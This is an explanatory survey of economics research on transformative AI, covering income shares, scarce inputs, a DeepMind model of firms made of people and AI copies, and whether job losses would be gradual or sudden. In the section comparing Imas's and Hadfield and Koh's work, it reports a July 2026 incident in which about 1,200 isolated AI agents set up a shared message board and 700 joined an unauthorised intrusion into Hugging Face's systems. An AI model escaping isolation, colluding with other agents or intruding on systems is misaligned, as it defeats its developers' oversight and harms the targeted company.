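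In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) show that people's share of income depends on whether AI only helps them think or can think without them. They consider AI that does every valuable task better than people, a higher bar than AGI. Production in their framework needs physical capital, which includes computers and robots, and thinking, which people and AI supply. If AI only helps people think, it becomes so plentiful that its share of income shrinks to nothing, and people keep everything that does not go to physical capital. Assuming that AI is a tool therefore means assuming that workers will do well. If AI can do the thinking alone, people's share shrinks instead, and nearly all income goes to physical capital.

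Ruan (2026) raises a more basic objection in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*. Economists developed their measures of value when labour and expertise were scarce, and price, profit and GDP may be poor measures of how well people live once that scarcity ends. For example, an AI tutor might do immense good but cost almost nothing, and a recommendation system might satisfy wants that it created. Ruan proposes judging an economy by how far it enables people to flourish. The paper deliberately contains no equations and cannot predict wages. It is better read as an argument about which outcomes to measure than as an alternative to the task model.

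### What stays scarce?

When inputs are complements, income tends to flow to the essential input that grows most slowly. That input was land in the first of Korinek's ages and labour in the second. Ruan lists many candidates for the next one, including land, energy, minerals, compute, attention, care and positional goods, which people value because others cannot have them.

Growiec and colleagues expect the scarce input to be compute and robots, because software can spread almost instantly to whatever hardware exists. Korinek and Suh would add that factories can make more chips, so a shortage of compute brings very high returns only until investors have built enough of it. After that, compute earns the same return as other capital. It could still earn most of national income because there would be so much of it, but owning a little would not make anyone rich.

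In one simulation, Korinek and Suh assume that an input in fixed supply, such as land, minerals or sunlight, earns 10% of income and that automation continues at its slow, business-as-usual pace. Wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 they are no higher than the return on a machine. Without the fixed input, wages would rise forever, because investment would keep them ahead of automation. The fixed input slows that investment. A modest shortage of something other than labour can therefore hurt workers a good deal.

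Positional goods are scarce by nature. If every household became ten times richer, the number of houses with the best view in London would stay the same, so their prices would rise, and most of the money would go to whoever already owned them. Competition for status can support wages only where people compete for somebody's work, such as an original painting or a famous chef's attention.

Imas puts more hope in the relational sector, where people pay partly for a human's involvement. The art-print experiment suggests that the premium for human involvement is largest when there is only one copy. Each lesson or therapy session is also one of a kind in a sense, so the premium might survive there, but a mass-produced human service would probably lose it.

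How much this could support wages depends on how people spend when they are much richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. AGI raises output to 1,000, and the only paid work left is in services that buyers want from a person. Total wages would be 200 if people spent 20% of their income on those services, 60 (the same as before) if they spent 6%, and 20 if they spent 2%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has observed how people spend at such incomes.

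Phil Trammell, Imas's fellow guest on the podcast, is associated with a bleaker view of the labour share. Growiec and colleagues cite his 2025 article with Patel among the work that predicts the share will fall steeply once machines can do all essential tasks. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveys models in which machines do essentially all work and can build more machines. Human services fit such models only as an exception, so the dispute is about how large that exception would be.

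Restrepo doubts that buyers' preference for human workers would be large. He asks the reader to imagine an AI that matches the world's best therapists, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is always available. He doubts that many people would insist on a human instead, or would keep a sick child from the best medical care because it lacked a human touch. On this view, a preference for people only raises the amount of compute needed to persuade buyers to choose AI. People might still do live performance and hospitality work, but the cost of that compute would cap their pay.

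Restrepo's argument is strongest where the customer wants a result, such as a correct diagnosis, and weaker where who does the work is part of what the customer is buying. No amount of compute can make a machine's painting the work of a particular artist. If richer buyers kept bidding up the price of such work without limit, it would meet Restrepo's definition of bottleneck work, but machines could not do it. The ceiling would then not apply, and the labour share need not fall to zero.

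A society might also choose to reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers. Enough of them would keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. But these jobs might not stay reserved. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify leaving defendants to humans, and people might be unable to tell a sufficiently good robot priest from a human one. Reserving jobs would also reduce output. In a simulation where a planner holds back automation to maximise wage growth, the loss is small at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost all the output it could have had.

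## How does the group model firms made of people and AI?

Firms play little role in the task model. It assumes that a firm twice the size produces exactly twice as much, so output is the same whether a thousand people work for one company or for a hundred. *Organizing Intelligence*, by Imas and colleagues, drops this assumption. Firms in its model become more or less productive as they grow, and both people and AI end up in the firms that value them most.

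### Firms compete, not single agents

Most tests of AI set one system against one person. In his November note, Imas called the solo agent "the wrong economic object", because the economy changes when organisations compete. An AI that beats any single employee may still lose to a team, and he thinks this partly explains why the economy has changed so little. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas and colleagues trace economic transformation to thresholds in how well AI agents work together, not only to their individual skills. According to an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), Sol Messing, who studies evaluation at Google DeepMind, said people used to ask whether AI could pass the bar exam and should now ask whether it could run a law firm.

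In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone, if organising work inside a firm saves money. Part of the answer is that a larger firm can divide work more finely, but each person has more colleagues to coordinate with. Two people writing software together can both keep the whole design in mind, but twenty people in several subteams spend more time in meetings, lose details when they hand work over, and begin to pursue their own subteam's goals. Beyond some size, called the Coasean ceiling, these problems outweigh the gain from dividing the work.

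The model gives every person and AI two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at particular tasks, such as coding or writing, and it raises output per worker by the same proportion whatever the firm's size. Coordination is the ability to work with others, and it determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows. The model uses a single number for coordination, which includes clear communication, a shared understanding of norms and a willingness to pursue the firm's goals instead of one's own.

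Imas and colleagues say people hit the ceiling because their attention is limited, much of what they know is hard to put into words, and they have their own careers to look after. Copies of an AI model might avoid all three problems because they share the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), can hand over a complete record of their work, and can all pursue one objective. Today's AI agents, however, coordinate badly.

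### How output depends on a firm's size

The paper's main example is an invented economy of fourteen people who code and write. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills at the two tasks. The harmonic mean of skills *a* and *b* is 2 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b*), which is low if either skill is low. Someone who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has an ordinary average of 5 but a harmonic mean of 1.8. Coding and writing are therefore complements, like cooking and serving in a restaurant.

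For a firm of *m* workers, the formula is:

output per worker = competence × e^(φ*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^coordination × 1/(1 + *m*)

The second factor is the gain from dividing work. Its size depends on φ, which Imas and colleagues set at 1.75. The factor rises from 2.4 for a single worker to 4.5 for six, then flattens out below 5.8. The third factor is the gain from workers building on their colleagues' work. The last is the loss from splitting their attention among those colleagues.

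If coordination equals one, the third and fourth factors cancel. If it is below one, together they are a drag on output per worker that gets worse as the firm grows. Output per worker then peaks at the size where the gain from dividing work a little further just equals the extra drag. In symbols, φ/(1 + *m*)² = (1 − coordination)/(1 + *m*), which gives the firm's best size:

*m** = φ/(1 − coordination) − 1

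With coordination of 0.75, the best size is 1.75/0.25 − 1, or six workers. It rises to 34 workers at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. Above one, there is no best size because output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows.

The formula for a firm's best size does not include competence, so better workers make a firm more productive but give it no reason to expand. Imas and colleagues admit that the formula is "a little 'ad hoc'", and their general results allow many others. But for much of the analysis they assume that skill does not affect the best size. This assumption is convenient but not obviously true of real firms, where a weak colleague also takes up other people's time.

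### Fourteen people without AI

Six coders, each with skills of 9 and 1 and coordination of 0.75, would produce 3.6 units each if they worked alone. If they formed one firm, the formula gives 1.8 × 4.48 × 4.30 ÷ 7, or about 5.0 units each. Twelve such coders would produce 4.8 each in one firm, so they would do better as two firms of six. In a firm of fifty, each would produce about 3.7, hardly more than alone.

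They sell in what Imas and colleagues call a deep market, where buyers will take any amount these people can produce at 0.3 per unit. (The unit of money is the cost of running one copy of an AI.) Firms compete for workers until all the revenue goes to pay, so a coder earns 0.3 × 4.96, or 1.49. That is about six times the outside option of 0.25, the least anyone will work for. Coders earn this much because there are only six of them and buyers would like more.

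Six writers, whose skills are the reverse of the coders', now join the example. A firm of three coders and three writers has an average skill of 5 at each task, so its competence is 5. Each member produces 13.8 units and earns 4.13. Pay has almost tripled, although nobody's skills have improved. Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence, meaning a team's ability to exceed each of its members by combining different skills. Copies of a single AI cannot do this among themselves, since they share the same strengths and weaknesses.

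According to 新智元, the group also tested 100 people in mathematics, verbal reasoning, science, pattern recognition, culture and economics. A person's score in one subject barely predicted their score in another, and pairs chosen for complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. The first result is a little surprising, because psychologists have usually found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The 32% is hard to interpret without knowing whether the pairs worked together or the researchers combined their separate scores. If the researchers only combined scores, the figure leaves out any losses from coordinating, which are the other half of the theory.

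The last two people are coordinators. They score 1 at both tasks, the worst in the economy, but their coordination is 0.97. Working alone, a coordinator would earn 0.70. Adding one to a team of three coders and three writers raises the best team size to seven. Total output rises from 83 to 91, although output per head falls from 13.8 to 13.0 because the coordinator is bad at coding and writing. Each coordinator earns 2.41. Under the paper's formula for the value of an extra worker, the coordinator contributes 8.0 units, of which about 5.1 come from better coordination and 2.9 from coding and writing.

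The same coordination skill is worth more in a larger firm. Raising average coordination by 0.01 increases output by about 2% in a firm of seven and about 5% in a firm of 174. This plausibly explains why big companies pay managers well, but it assumes that part of a manager's value is a trait that raises the whole team's average coordination. Real managers perform tasks such as assigning work and settling disputes, and the model has no hierarchy in which they could do so.

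### Adding AI that firms can copy

Any firm can now run as many copies of an AI as it wants, at a compute cost of 1 per copy. There are still only six coders. The economy also has a second, small market (the paper's "niche market"), where the price falls steadily as sales rise and buyers want at most 200 units. Without AI, people didn't sell there because they could sell everything in the deep market at a better price.

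Imas and colleagues calculate what happens with four kinds of AI:

| AI | AI task skill | AI coordination | Coder's or writer's pay | Coordinator's pay | Coders and writers in work | Coordinators in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 12 | 2 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 12 | 2 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 12 | 2 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 12 | 0.97 |
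| ASI | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 | 0 |

The rows are separate snapshots, not a timeline. AI could become very skilled before it cooperates well, or the reverse. The model also allows fractions of a job, so 0.97 of a coordinator can be employed.

**Minimal AGI** has the average competence and coordination of the fourteen people when each works alone. A firm of about seven copies produces 4.9 units per copy, so a unit costs 0.20 to make. Anyone can set up another firm like it, and the price in the deep market falls from 0.30 to 0.20. Coders' and writers' pay drops by 30% and coordinators' by 46%, but everyone keeps a job. A mixed team of coders and writers still produces 13.8 units per person. AI with this level of coordination would need a skill of about 4.7 at both tasks to match that, nearly three times the average person's solo score.

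The cost of compute sets the wage of 2.90. About seven of the twelve coders and writers now work in firms that otherwise consist of AI copies. Each worker saves the firm from running 2.9 copies, so the firm will pay up to 2.90 for each worker, and other employers have to match that. This is close to Restrepo's ceiling on wages, except that a worker's value here depends on who else is in the firm. A coder is worth more to a team that is short of good coding.

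In his note, Imas concluded that AI will probably affect wages before employment or market structure. That follows in the example because people accept lower pay and their outside option of 0.25 is far below what they were earning. Many real employers find it hard to cut pay and would reduce hiring first.

**Supercompetent AI** is better than everyone at both tasks but coordinates no better than before. AI firms still work best with about seven copies, but each copy now makes 35 units, and the price in the deep market falls below 0.03. Coders and writers move to the small market, where they form two firms of six and earn 0.39. The coordinators join AI firms and earn 0.48, of which about 0.39 is for their coordination and 0.08 for their task skills. They had the lowest scores on solo tests and are now the best-paid people in the economy. 新智元 emphasised this reversal, but the coordinators earn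 only a fifth of what they earned before AI, and they rank first because the others lost even more.

These pay cuts are measured against the cost of compute, and the goods that the firms sell become cheaper too. A coder's pay would buy about 14 units of those goods whether there is no AI, minimal AGI or supercompetent AI. Coders become poorer only in how much they can buy of everything else, such as housing, which the model leaves out. How badly a 90% pay cut would hurt them therefore depends on how much of their spending goes on things that AI has made cheap.

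**Supercooperative AI** has the modest task skills of minimal AGI but has crossed the coordination threshold, with a coordination of 1.60 in the example. A single AI firm takes over the deep market, where its cost per unit tends to zero, and people can earn a living only in the small market. The twelve coders and writers could make 165 units there by themselves, and buyers want at most 200, so the price is low and the coders and writers earn 0.41. Nearly all of them work in human-only firms with a few coordinators. The rest work in a mixed firm where AI copies make up about 30% of the workforce and replace human coordinators. About half of the coordinators' jobs disappear because AI now provides coordination.

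In the example, **artificial superintelligence** beats everyone at both tasks and at coordination, and is also over the threshold. Both coordinators lose their jobs, but all the coders and writers stay employed in the small market, where their low pay makes them competitive. A copy there makes about 51 units and a person about 14, but the copy costs 1 and the person 0.27, so a unit costs the same from either. People keep these jobs through comparative advantage, but only by a small margin. If copies became about 8% more productive, people would have to accept 0.25, the least they will work for, to compete. Imas and colleagues say the snapshot describes an economy around the threshold of ASI, and they do not consider human employment if ASI improves further.

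The paper has two definitions of minimal AGI, which can conflict. In the example, a minimal AGI must have at least an average individual's abilities, but must not beat the best human at every task or cross the coordination threshold. In the general model, an AI qualifies if its abilities lie within the range of averages that a team of people could have. An AI with exactly a coordinator's abilities meets the general definition, since a team of coordinators has those averages, but it is too bad at coding and writing to meet the example's. Taken literally, the general definition also excludes the example's own AI. A team from this economy with task skills averaging only 1.69 would have to consist mostly of coordinators, so its average coordination would be about 0.93, not the AI's 0.78.

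The wage figures don't depend on the label, but forecasts of when minimal AGI will arrive do. The coordination thresholds are even easier to misread, because "supercooperative" is an absolute standard. In this example, an AI with a coordination of 0.98 would fall short of it despite coordinating better than any human.

### When one AI firm takes over a market

Below the threshold, a growing market gets more firms, each with a smaller share. If AI firms work best with seven copies, for example, a market that doubles in size needs about twice as many firms. Above the threshold, one large firm always produces more cheaply than two smaller ones. The number of copies it needs for a large output *Q* is roughly proportional to *Q*^(1/coordination). With coordination of 1.60, ten times the output takes only about four times as many copies, and two firms that split the market equally would together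 need 30% more copies than a single firm.

Imas and colleagues prove that as such a market grows without limit, almost all output ends up in firms as large as the market. They measure this with a version of the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares. Ten equal firms score 0.1 and a single firm scores 1. In the model, the index tends to 1 for any AI above the threshold, whereas every firm's share tends to zero if the AI is below it. The result does not depend on AI getting better at tasks, so an economy close to the threshold could reorganise after a gain in coordination too small to appear on any benchmark.

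Just above the threshold, though, the advantage of size is small. At a coordination of 1.05, splitting the market between two firms costs only about 3% more. At that level, a firm would need roughly a million copies before each one produced twice as much as it would in a very large firm with coordination of exactly one. The cheapest arrangement always wins in the model, so a 3% saving is enough for one firm to serve the whole market. In a real market, customers' habits or a good location could easily outweigh that saving.

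The giant firm in the model also behaves better than a real monopolist probably would. Imas and colleagues assume that an outsider can propose to replace the whole industry, and that the proposal succeeds if consumers and workers all end up at least as well off. The industry that no such proposal can replace creates the most total value, and every firm in it breaks even. A real monopolist would have an incentive to restrict supply and raise prices, as the single AI company does in Jackson and Kanik's model. The result is therefore better evidence about the number of firms than about their prices. Imas and colleagues also expect regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent such extreme concentration in practice.

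A small market can keep a mix of AI firms and human teams. If buyers want only 200 units, an AI firm cannot grow large enough to use its advantage, so cheap human teams can still compete. People might therefore keep work in local or specialised trades after AI has taken over mass production, although the model gives little reason to expect those trades to pay well.

Whether people and AI share a firm depends on how they differ. In one of the paper's smaller examples, people and AI have identical task skills but people coordinate much better. They work in separate firms because people would lose much of that advantage by mixing with poor coordinators. In another example, they coordinate equally well, but people are better at one task and AI at the other, so every firm is half human and half AI. How they differ also affects whether jobs would disappear gradually or all at once.

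Firms can start to change size before AI's coordination ability reaches the threshold of one. If AI becomes better at coordinating than people but stays below that threshold, a firm has more reason to replace people with AI as it grows. Doing so raises the firm's average coordination ability and makes further growth worthwhile. If people are still better at coordinating, replacing them lowers the average and slows the firm's growth.

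Once AI is well past the threshold, firms begin to shrink again. Each copy in a large firm produces so much that fewer are needed to supply everything buyers want. Suppose buyers want 200,000 units and AI has the task skills of minimal AGI. With coordination of 0.95, the market would contain many firms of 34 copies. At 1.05, a single firm would supply the whole market with about 12,800 copies, and at 1.60 it would need only about 500. The number of copies would then be a poor measure of a firm's power, since the firm of 500 controls the market as completely as the firm of 12,800.

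### Other accounts of AI and the firm

Koh had worked on AI and the boundaries of firms before the DeepMind paper. *An Economy of AI Agents*, a handbook chapter by Hadfield and Koh (2025), surveys open questions for economists, including how firms could fit AI agents into complex production, what would happen to firm size and market power, and how the law might have to redraw the boundary of the firm. The chapter is broader and more speculative than *Organizing Intelligence*, which makes one of the chapter's questions precise enough to calculate an answer but has to leave out some of what made it difficult.

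*Organizing Intelligence* covers the cost of coordinating inside a firm but omits the cost of doing business between firms. Coase's explanation compares the two, since a company will hire a lawyer or buy legal advice from outside, whichever is cheaper. Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to make markets work more smoothly by searching for products and checking prices on their own. If finding and managing an outside supplier became almost free, companies could buy more of what they need from others and stay small. The case for giant firms is therefore weaker if both costs fall together. Imas and colleagues acknowledge other work on how AI might reduce the costs of using markets, but they do not weigh this effect against the falling cost of coordinating inside the firm.

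The two works also differ in how far they trust AI agents to pursue a common goal. Imas and colleagues suggest that copies of a model could "execute a common objective". Hadfield and Koh warn that developers cannot be sure what goals their systems have learned, and they compare the problem to writing an employment contract that covers every situation. Imas and colleagues recount an incident from July 2026 that supports this warning. During cybersecurity tests, roughly 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other set up a shared message board, and 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents worked together well, but on something their developers did not want, and a single number for coordination can't distinguish that from a failure to work together.

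Hadfield and Koh offer one reason to think AI agents could eventually cooperate better than people. Two programs may be able to read each other's source code before they act. In the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, a program can be written to cooperate only with programs that will cooperate in return. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that mutual cooperation can then be stable even if the players meet only once. People have to rely on reputation, contracts or trust, which are harder to maintain in larger organisations.

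Firms could also grow larger without AI agents cooperating. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) starts from Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planning fails because useful knowledge is scattered among many people. In the paper's example of a café chain, a local manager who owns the shop and its ovens has a good reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because the knowledge will still be valuable if the manager falls out with head office. Head office can't easily acquire that knowledge, so it makes sense to leave the manager in control. If AI can extract that knowledge from sales records and send it to head office, much of the case for local control disappears.

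The remaining trade-off is between coordination and incentives. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, central ownership is certain to be better if λ > 1 + 3α, where λ is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when head office directs all the cafés together, and α is the fraction of the effort's value that the manager could realise without head office. If α is a half, joint direction must make the effort more than two and a half times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership is better. If α is zero, any gain from joint direction is enough.

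Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. This could happen while AI agents are still bad at working in teams, because it only requires AI to collect and process information for whoever is in charge. Imas and colleagues think that while AI is skilled but coordinates poorly, human managers will be able to do more with AI agents and firms may shrink. They expect giant firms to appear only after the threshold, so the two models agree on the long run but differ on firm size before then.

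## Would AI replace workers gradually or suddenly?

People in the DeepMind model mostly keep their jobs as AI improves, because they would work for as little as a quarter of what it costs to run one AI copy. To study job losses, Imas and colleagues raise the lowest pay people would accept (their "outside option") to the full cost of a copy, so people can no longer keep their jobs by working for less. Whether they lose those jobs gradually or all at once depends on whether they work alongside AI or in separate firms.

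### Two ways to lose a job

In the gradual example, AI coordination stays at 0.96 while AI skill at both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4. One firm of about eleven workers serves the small market. Initially, 4.58 of them are human coders and writers, and the rest are AI. An equal mix of coders and writers has an average skill of 5, which raises the firm's competence, but they coordinate less well than AI, at 0.75. As AI skill rises, people add less, and the firm replaces them with AI copies. It employs 2.39 people when AI skill reaches 3.15 and none at about 3.3.

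This example begins late in the transition. By then, 7.4 of the twelve coders and writers are already out of work, along with both coordinators, because the human-only firms in the small market are gone. The example therefore shows the last jobs disappearing smoothly, but it doesn't show that the whole transition would be smooth.

In the sudden example, AI skill stays at 4 and coordination rises from 0.80. All twelve coders and writers have jobs at first. Human teams of six produce 13.8 units per person, while an AI-only firm produces 12.2 per copy. When the AI firm's coordination reaches about 0.852, a copy produces as much as a person and costs the same. Any further improvement lets AI-only firms undercut every human team, and employment drops from twelve to zero.

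Pay falls more smoothly than employment here. Coders and writers earn 1.14 when AI coordination is 0.80, and their pay falls to 1 by the time the jobs disappear. In the model, losing the job then leaves them no worse off, because they were earning only what they could get without working. Few people who lose a job in a real economy would agree. Pay falling before employment does fit the prediction in Imas's November note that AI will affect wages first. In the gradual example, workers couldn't see the remaining job losses coming from their pay, which has already reached its floor of 1 and stays there while those jobs disappear.

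### Do people and AI produce more together?

Whether AI would replace workers gradually or suddenly depends on whether a mixed firm produces more than the same people and AI copies would produce in separate firms. If it does, firms mix, and the best human share shifts a little each time AI improves. If separate firms produce more, every firm is all human or all AI, and the cheaper kind takes the work. Economists call the first case concave and the second convex, after the shape of the curve of best output per worker against the human share of the workforce.

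Complementary skills favour mixing people and AI in the same firm, but differences in coordination favour separate firms. In the paper's small example where people and AI have opposite strengths, a firm that is half people and half AI produces 1.89 units per worker, compared with 1.68 in separate firms. In its example where the two differ only in coordination, set at 0.8 for people and 0.4 for AI, the mixed firm produces 1.26 units per worker, compared with an average of 1.36 in separate firms.

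Better AI task skills can remove jobs gradually or suddenly, and so can better AI coordination. In two of the paper's other examples, only AI's task skills improve. The human share of the workforce falls gradually from about two-thirds to zero in one, and human firms vanish at a single skill level in the other. Jobs can also disappear gradually as AI coordination improves, provided that mixed firms remain the more productive kind.

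The curve can change shape along the way. In the sudden example, coders and writers start in mixed firms and move into human-only firms shortly before AI replaces them. By the paper's formula, a half-human firm produces about 0.3% more per worker than separate firms when AI coordination is 0.80, but about 0.04% less at the tipping point. That 0.04% difference is why all twelve jobs are lost at once. A real company might accept so small a loss to avoid the trouble of breaking up its mixed team. The result would be more robust if people and AI differed more in coordination, as in the small example where mixing them reduces output by 7%.

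Imas and colleagues note that if the curve turns from concave to convex, unemployment could rise slowly and then spike. A long period of gradual change would then be poor evidence that later change will be gradual. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, also predicts slow and then sudden change, but attributes this pattern to exponential progress in AI. In the DeepMind model, employment could collapse even if AI improved at a steady pace.

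### When the last person leaves

For firms that mix people and AI, the paper gives a condition for the point at which nobody has a job. It applies to an economy with one type of person, where workers divide their time among tasks. People leave production when:

best relative task productivity + coordination lead × log(1 + firm size) ≤ outside option ÷ compute cost

The first term is a person's productivity divided by the AI's, on the task where people do best relative to the AI. The coordination lead is human coordination minus AI coordination, the firm size is the best size for an all-AI firm, and the logarithm is natural. The left side is the value of the first person an all-AI firm might hire, and the right side is the least that person would accept, both measured in AI copies.

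In the paper's example, AI is twice as productive as people at every task, so the first term is 0.5. Human coordination is 0.95, the outside option is 0.6 and a copy costs 1. The firm sizes in the table come from the earlier formula for a firm's best size, with φ set to 0.5 instead of 1.75.

| AI coordination | Best size of an all-AI firm | Value of the coordination lead | Left side | Do people have jobs? |
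|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.5 | 0.15 × 0.92 = 0.14 | 0.64 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 2.3 | 0.10 × 1.20 = 0.12 | 0.62 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 3.2 | 0.07 × 1.43 = 0.10 | 0.60 | On the threshold |
| 0.90 | 4.0 | 0.05 × 1.61 = 0.08 | 0.58 | No |

The last person leaves when AI coordination reaches about 0.88. People still coordinate better than AI at that point, but not by enough to make up for being half as productive.

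A similar calculation explains the end of the gradual example, where the strengths are reversed. When people exit, they have 1.52 times the AI's skill, but their coordination is 0.21 lower. In a firm of nearly eleven, that shortfall subtracts 0.21 × 2.46, or 0.52. This leaves 1, which equals the ratio of the outside option to the cost of a copy.

The first term depends only on the task where people compare best with AI. Suppose AI were ten times as productive as people on ninety-nine tasks but only 25% more productive on the hundredth. The first term would be 0.8, enough to keep somebody in work at a ratio of 0.6, and further progress on the other ninety-nine tasks would not change it. But the condition doesn't determine how many people would have jobs, and a single task might not need many.

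The price of compute matters as much as what AI can do. If the price halved, the ratio on the right would double to 1.2, and people would be out of work in every row of the table even if AI didn't improve. If the price doubled, the ratio would be 0.3, and people would still have jobs when AI coordinated as well as they did. To predict when jobs will go, we therefore need to forecast both what AI will be able to do and what it will cost.

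### Why better AI can raise someone's pay

In a firm that employs both people and AI, a person's pay equals what the firm saves by running fewer copies of the AI. Better AI changes this saving directly, which Imas and colleagues call the technology effect. It also leads the firm to change its size, its share of AI workers and the kinds of people it employs, and the effect of those changes on pay is the reorganisation effect.

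The table can be used to separate the two effects. When AI coordination is 0.80, an all-AI firm would pay its first human 0.64. If AI coordination rose to 0.85 and the firm stayed at 1.5 copies, the paper's formula implies that the offer would fall to about 0.60. But the firm reorganises and grows to 2.3 copies, which makes a good coordinator more valuable, so the offer falls only to 0.62, about half as far.

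Firms' growth can also more than make up the loss. In another example, AI gets better at both tasks and coordination. Human coordinators' pay would fall throughout if firms didn't change, but firms grow, and the coordinators' pay rises before further progress in AI brings it down.

The model allows this reversal, but the example is a poor guide to how likely it is for real managers. Its human coordinators have a coordination level of 1.5, which is already past the threshold that is supposed to make AI so disruptive. The best coordinator in the fourteen-person economy has a level of 0.97.

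Reorganisation can also reduce pay by eliminating an employer. In one example, two human-only firms supply less than 0.01% of the market but keep pay about 8% above the outside option because they employ all the available workers. Once AI coordination passes 1, large AI firms undercut them and the extra pay disappears, even though AI is no better at any task. The drop is a true jump only in an infinitely large market, while in finite markets it is a slope that steepens as the market grows. Tracking such an economy by firms' shares of output would probably miss the employers that were holding up wages.

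### How far the assumptions drive the result

The model does not include time, so "sudden" means that jobs go at one level of AI ability, which could still take years. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs point out in *Transformative AI and Firms* that firms find it costly to change their internal processes, and that the necessary know-how and systems typically take many years to build up. They add that this gives an opening to new firms, which have no old structure to dismantle. These costs would therefore slow the replacement of people inside existing firms more than they would slow the arrival of AI-only competitors. AI agents might also shorten the delay by building up the know-how themselves. Gradual replacement could also be quick, since the AI in that example needs only a 10% gain in skill to remove the last 4.58 jobs.

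The supply of compute is another reason to doubt that AI would replace workers suddenly. Firms in the model can rent any number of AI copies at the same price. Just past the tipping point, at a coordination of 0.86, AI-only firms are about 2% more productive than human teams that cost the same. If demand from firms replacing people raised the price of compute by 2%, that advantage would vanish, and firms could replace more people only as more compute became available. In Restrepo (2025), the price of compute changes with the value of its other uses. Chatterji and colleagues expect the cost of capital to rise quickly if very capable AI needs a lot of it. Higher prices for compute or capital would make the model's sudden loss of twelve jobs more gradual.

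The outside option matters just as much. If it had stayed at 0.25 in the sudden example, all twelve people could have kept their jobs past 0.852 by accepting less, with a long decline in pay instead of a collapse in employment. By the paper's formula for separate firms, they would still earn about 0.6 as AI coordination approached 1. Real workers differ in their savings, other job prospects and the benefits they can claim, so some would leave well before others.

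The model also includes only one type of AI, which is a more serious omission because it leads the model to overstate how well workers would do. Mosaic intelligence gives human teams an edge only because copies of one AI lack it. Suppose a supplier sold one AI with a coder's abilities and another with a writer's. Alone, each would score 1.8, only slightly above the average person's 1.69. But a firm could replace any coder or writer with an AI of identical abilities at a price of 1, so coders and writers would earn at most 1, compared with 2.90 under the paper's version of minimal AGI. This is not a remote possibility, because companies can already choose between AI models from several developers.

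People, by contrast, never retrain or learn to coordinate better, and AI creates no new tasks for them. Buyers' demand doesn't depend on wages, so the firms' sales don't fall when twelve people lose their jobs.

The AI in the model can also run a firm by itself. Chatterji and colleagues describe a different model, by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, which distinguishes AI that can complete projects on its own from AI that can only help people. AI that can only help raises output less, but it benefits workers with less knowledge. If the law required a person to take part in every project, AI-only firms could not exist, so they could not suddenly replace workers, however capable the AI was.

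The model also leaves out who owns the AI, so the rent that firms pay for each copy goes to nobody in particular. Imas and colleagues prove that better AI never reduces the total surplus, meaning the value of output to buyers minus the cost of the people and compute used to make it, because a firm with better AI can produce what it did before with no more inputs, and usually fewer. But people who live on their wages may not share in a larger surplus. Jacobs and Imas take up redistribution separately.

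Imas and colleagues say repeatedly that their scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model leaves out regulation and rival AI suppliers, which they expect to help prevent a single giant firm. In their appendix, they report checking whether a new firm could enter at a profit at 47 points in the sudden example and only four in the gradual one. These checks make errors less likely but don't prove that the results hold between those points.

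No detailed published critique of the paper seems to have appeared yet. Early press coverage was more definite than the paper. 新智元 described the four kinds of AI as gates that the economy passes through one after another, and told readers to worry about their pay before their jobs. In the paper, the order of events depends on which abilities improve first, how people and AI combine, and what people would accept to stay in work.

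One of the paper's premises is challenged by *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD. It finds that an existing catalogue of failures in 1,642 runs of multi-agent AI systems fits almost perfectly into the problems that organisation scholars have long identified in human groups. This counts against the idea that copies of an AI will escape those problems simply because they are copies, though they may still learn to solve them better than people do.

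## What do the data show so far?

AI has had little visible effect on total employment so far. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, 2026). The clearest warning sign is that several studies find worsening job prospects for workers in their early twenties whose jobs AI can partly do. Economists disagree about how much of this decline is due to AI.

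### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked American jobs using payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for one in six US workers. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, a measure of how much of the work AI could do or speed up. According to their summary of the paper's August 2026 revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier, and experienced workers have no comparable gap.

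A good part of the 19% gap comes from employment growth in less exposed occupations, so the gap does not mean that a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs. Their numbers fell by about 11% after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, while employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is a gap of 19%. If employment in the less exposed occupations had stayed level, the gap would have been 11%. Anything that drew young people into less exposed work would widen the gap, even if AI had no effect.

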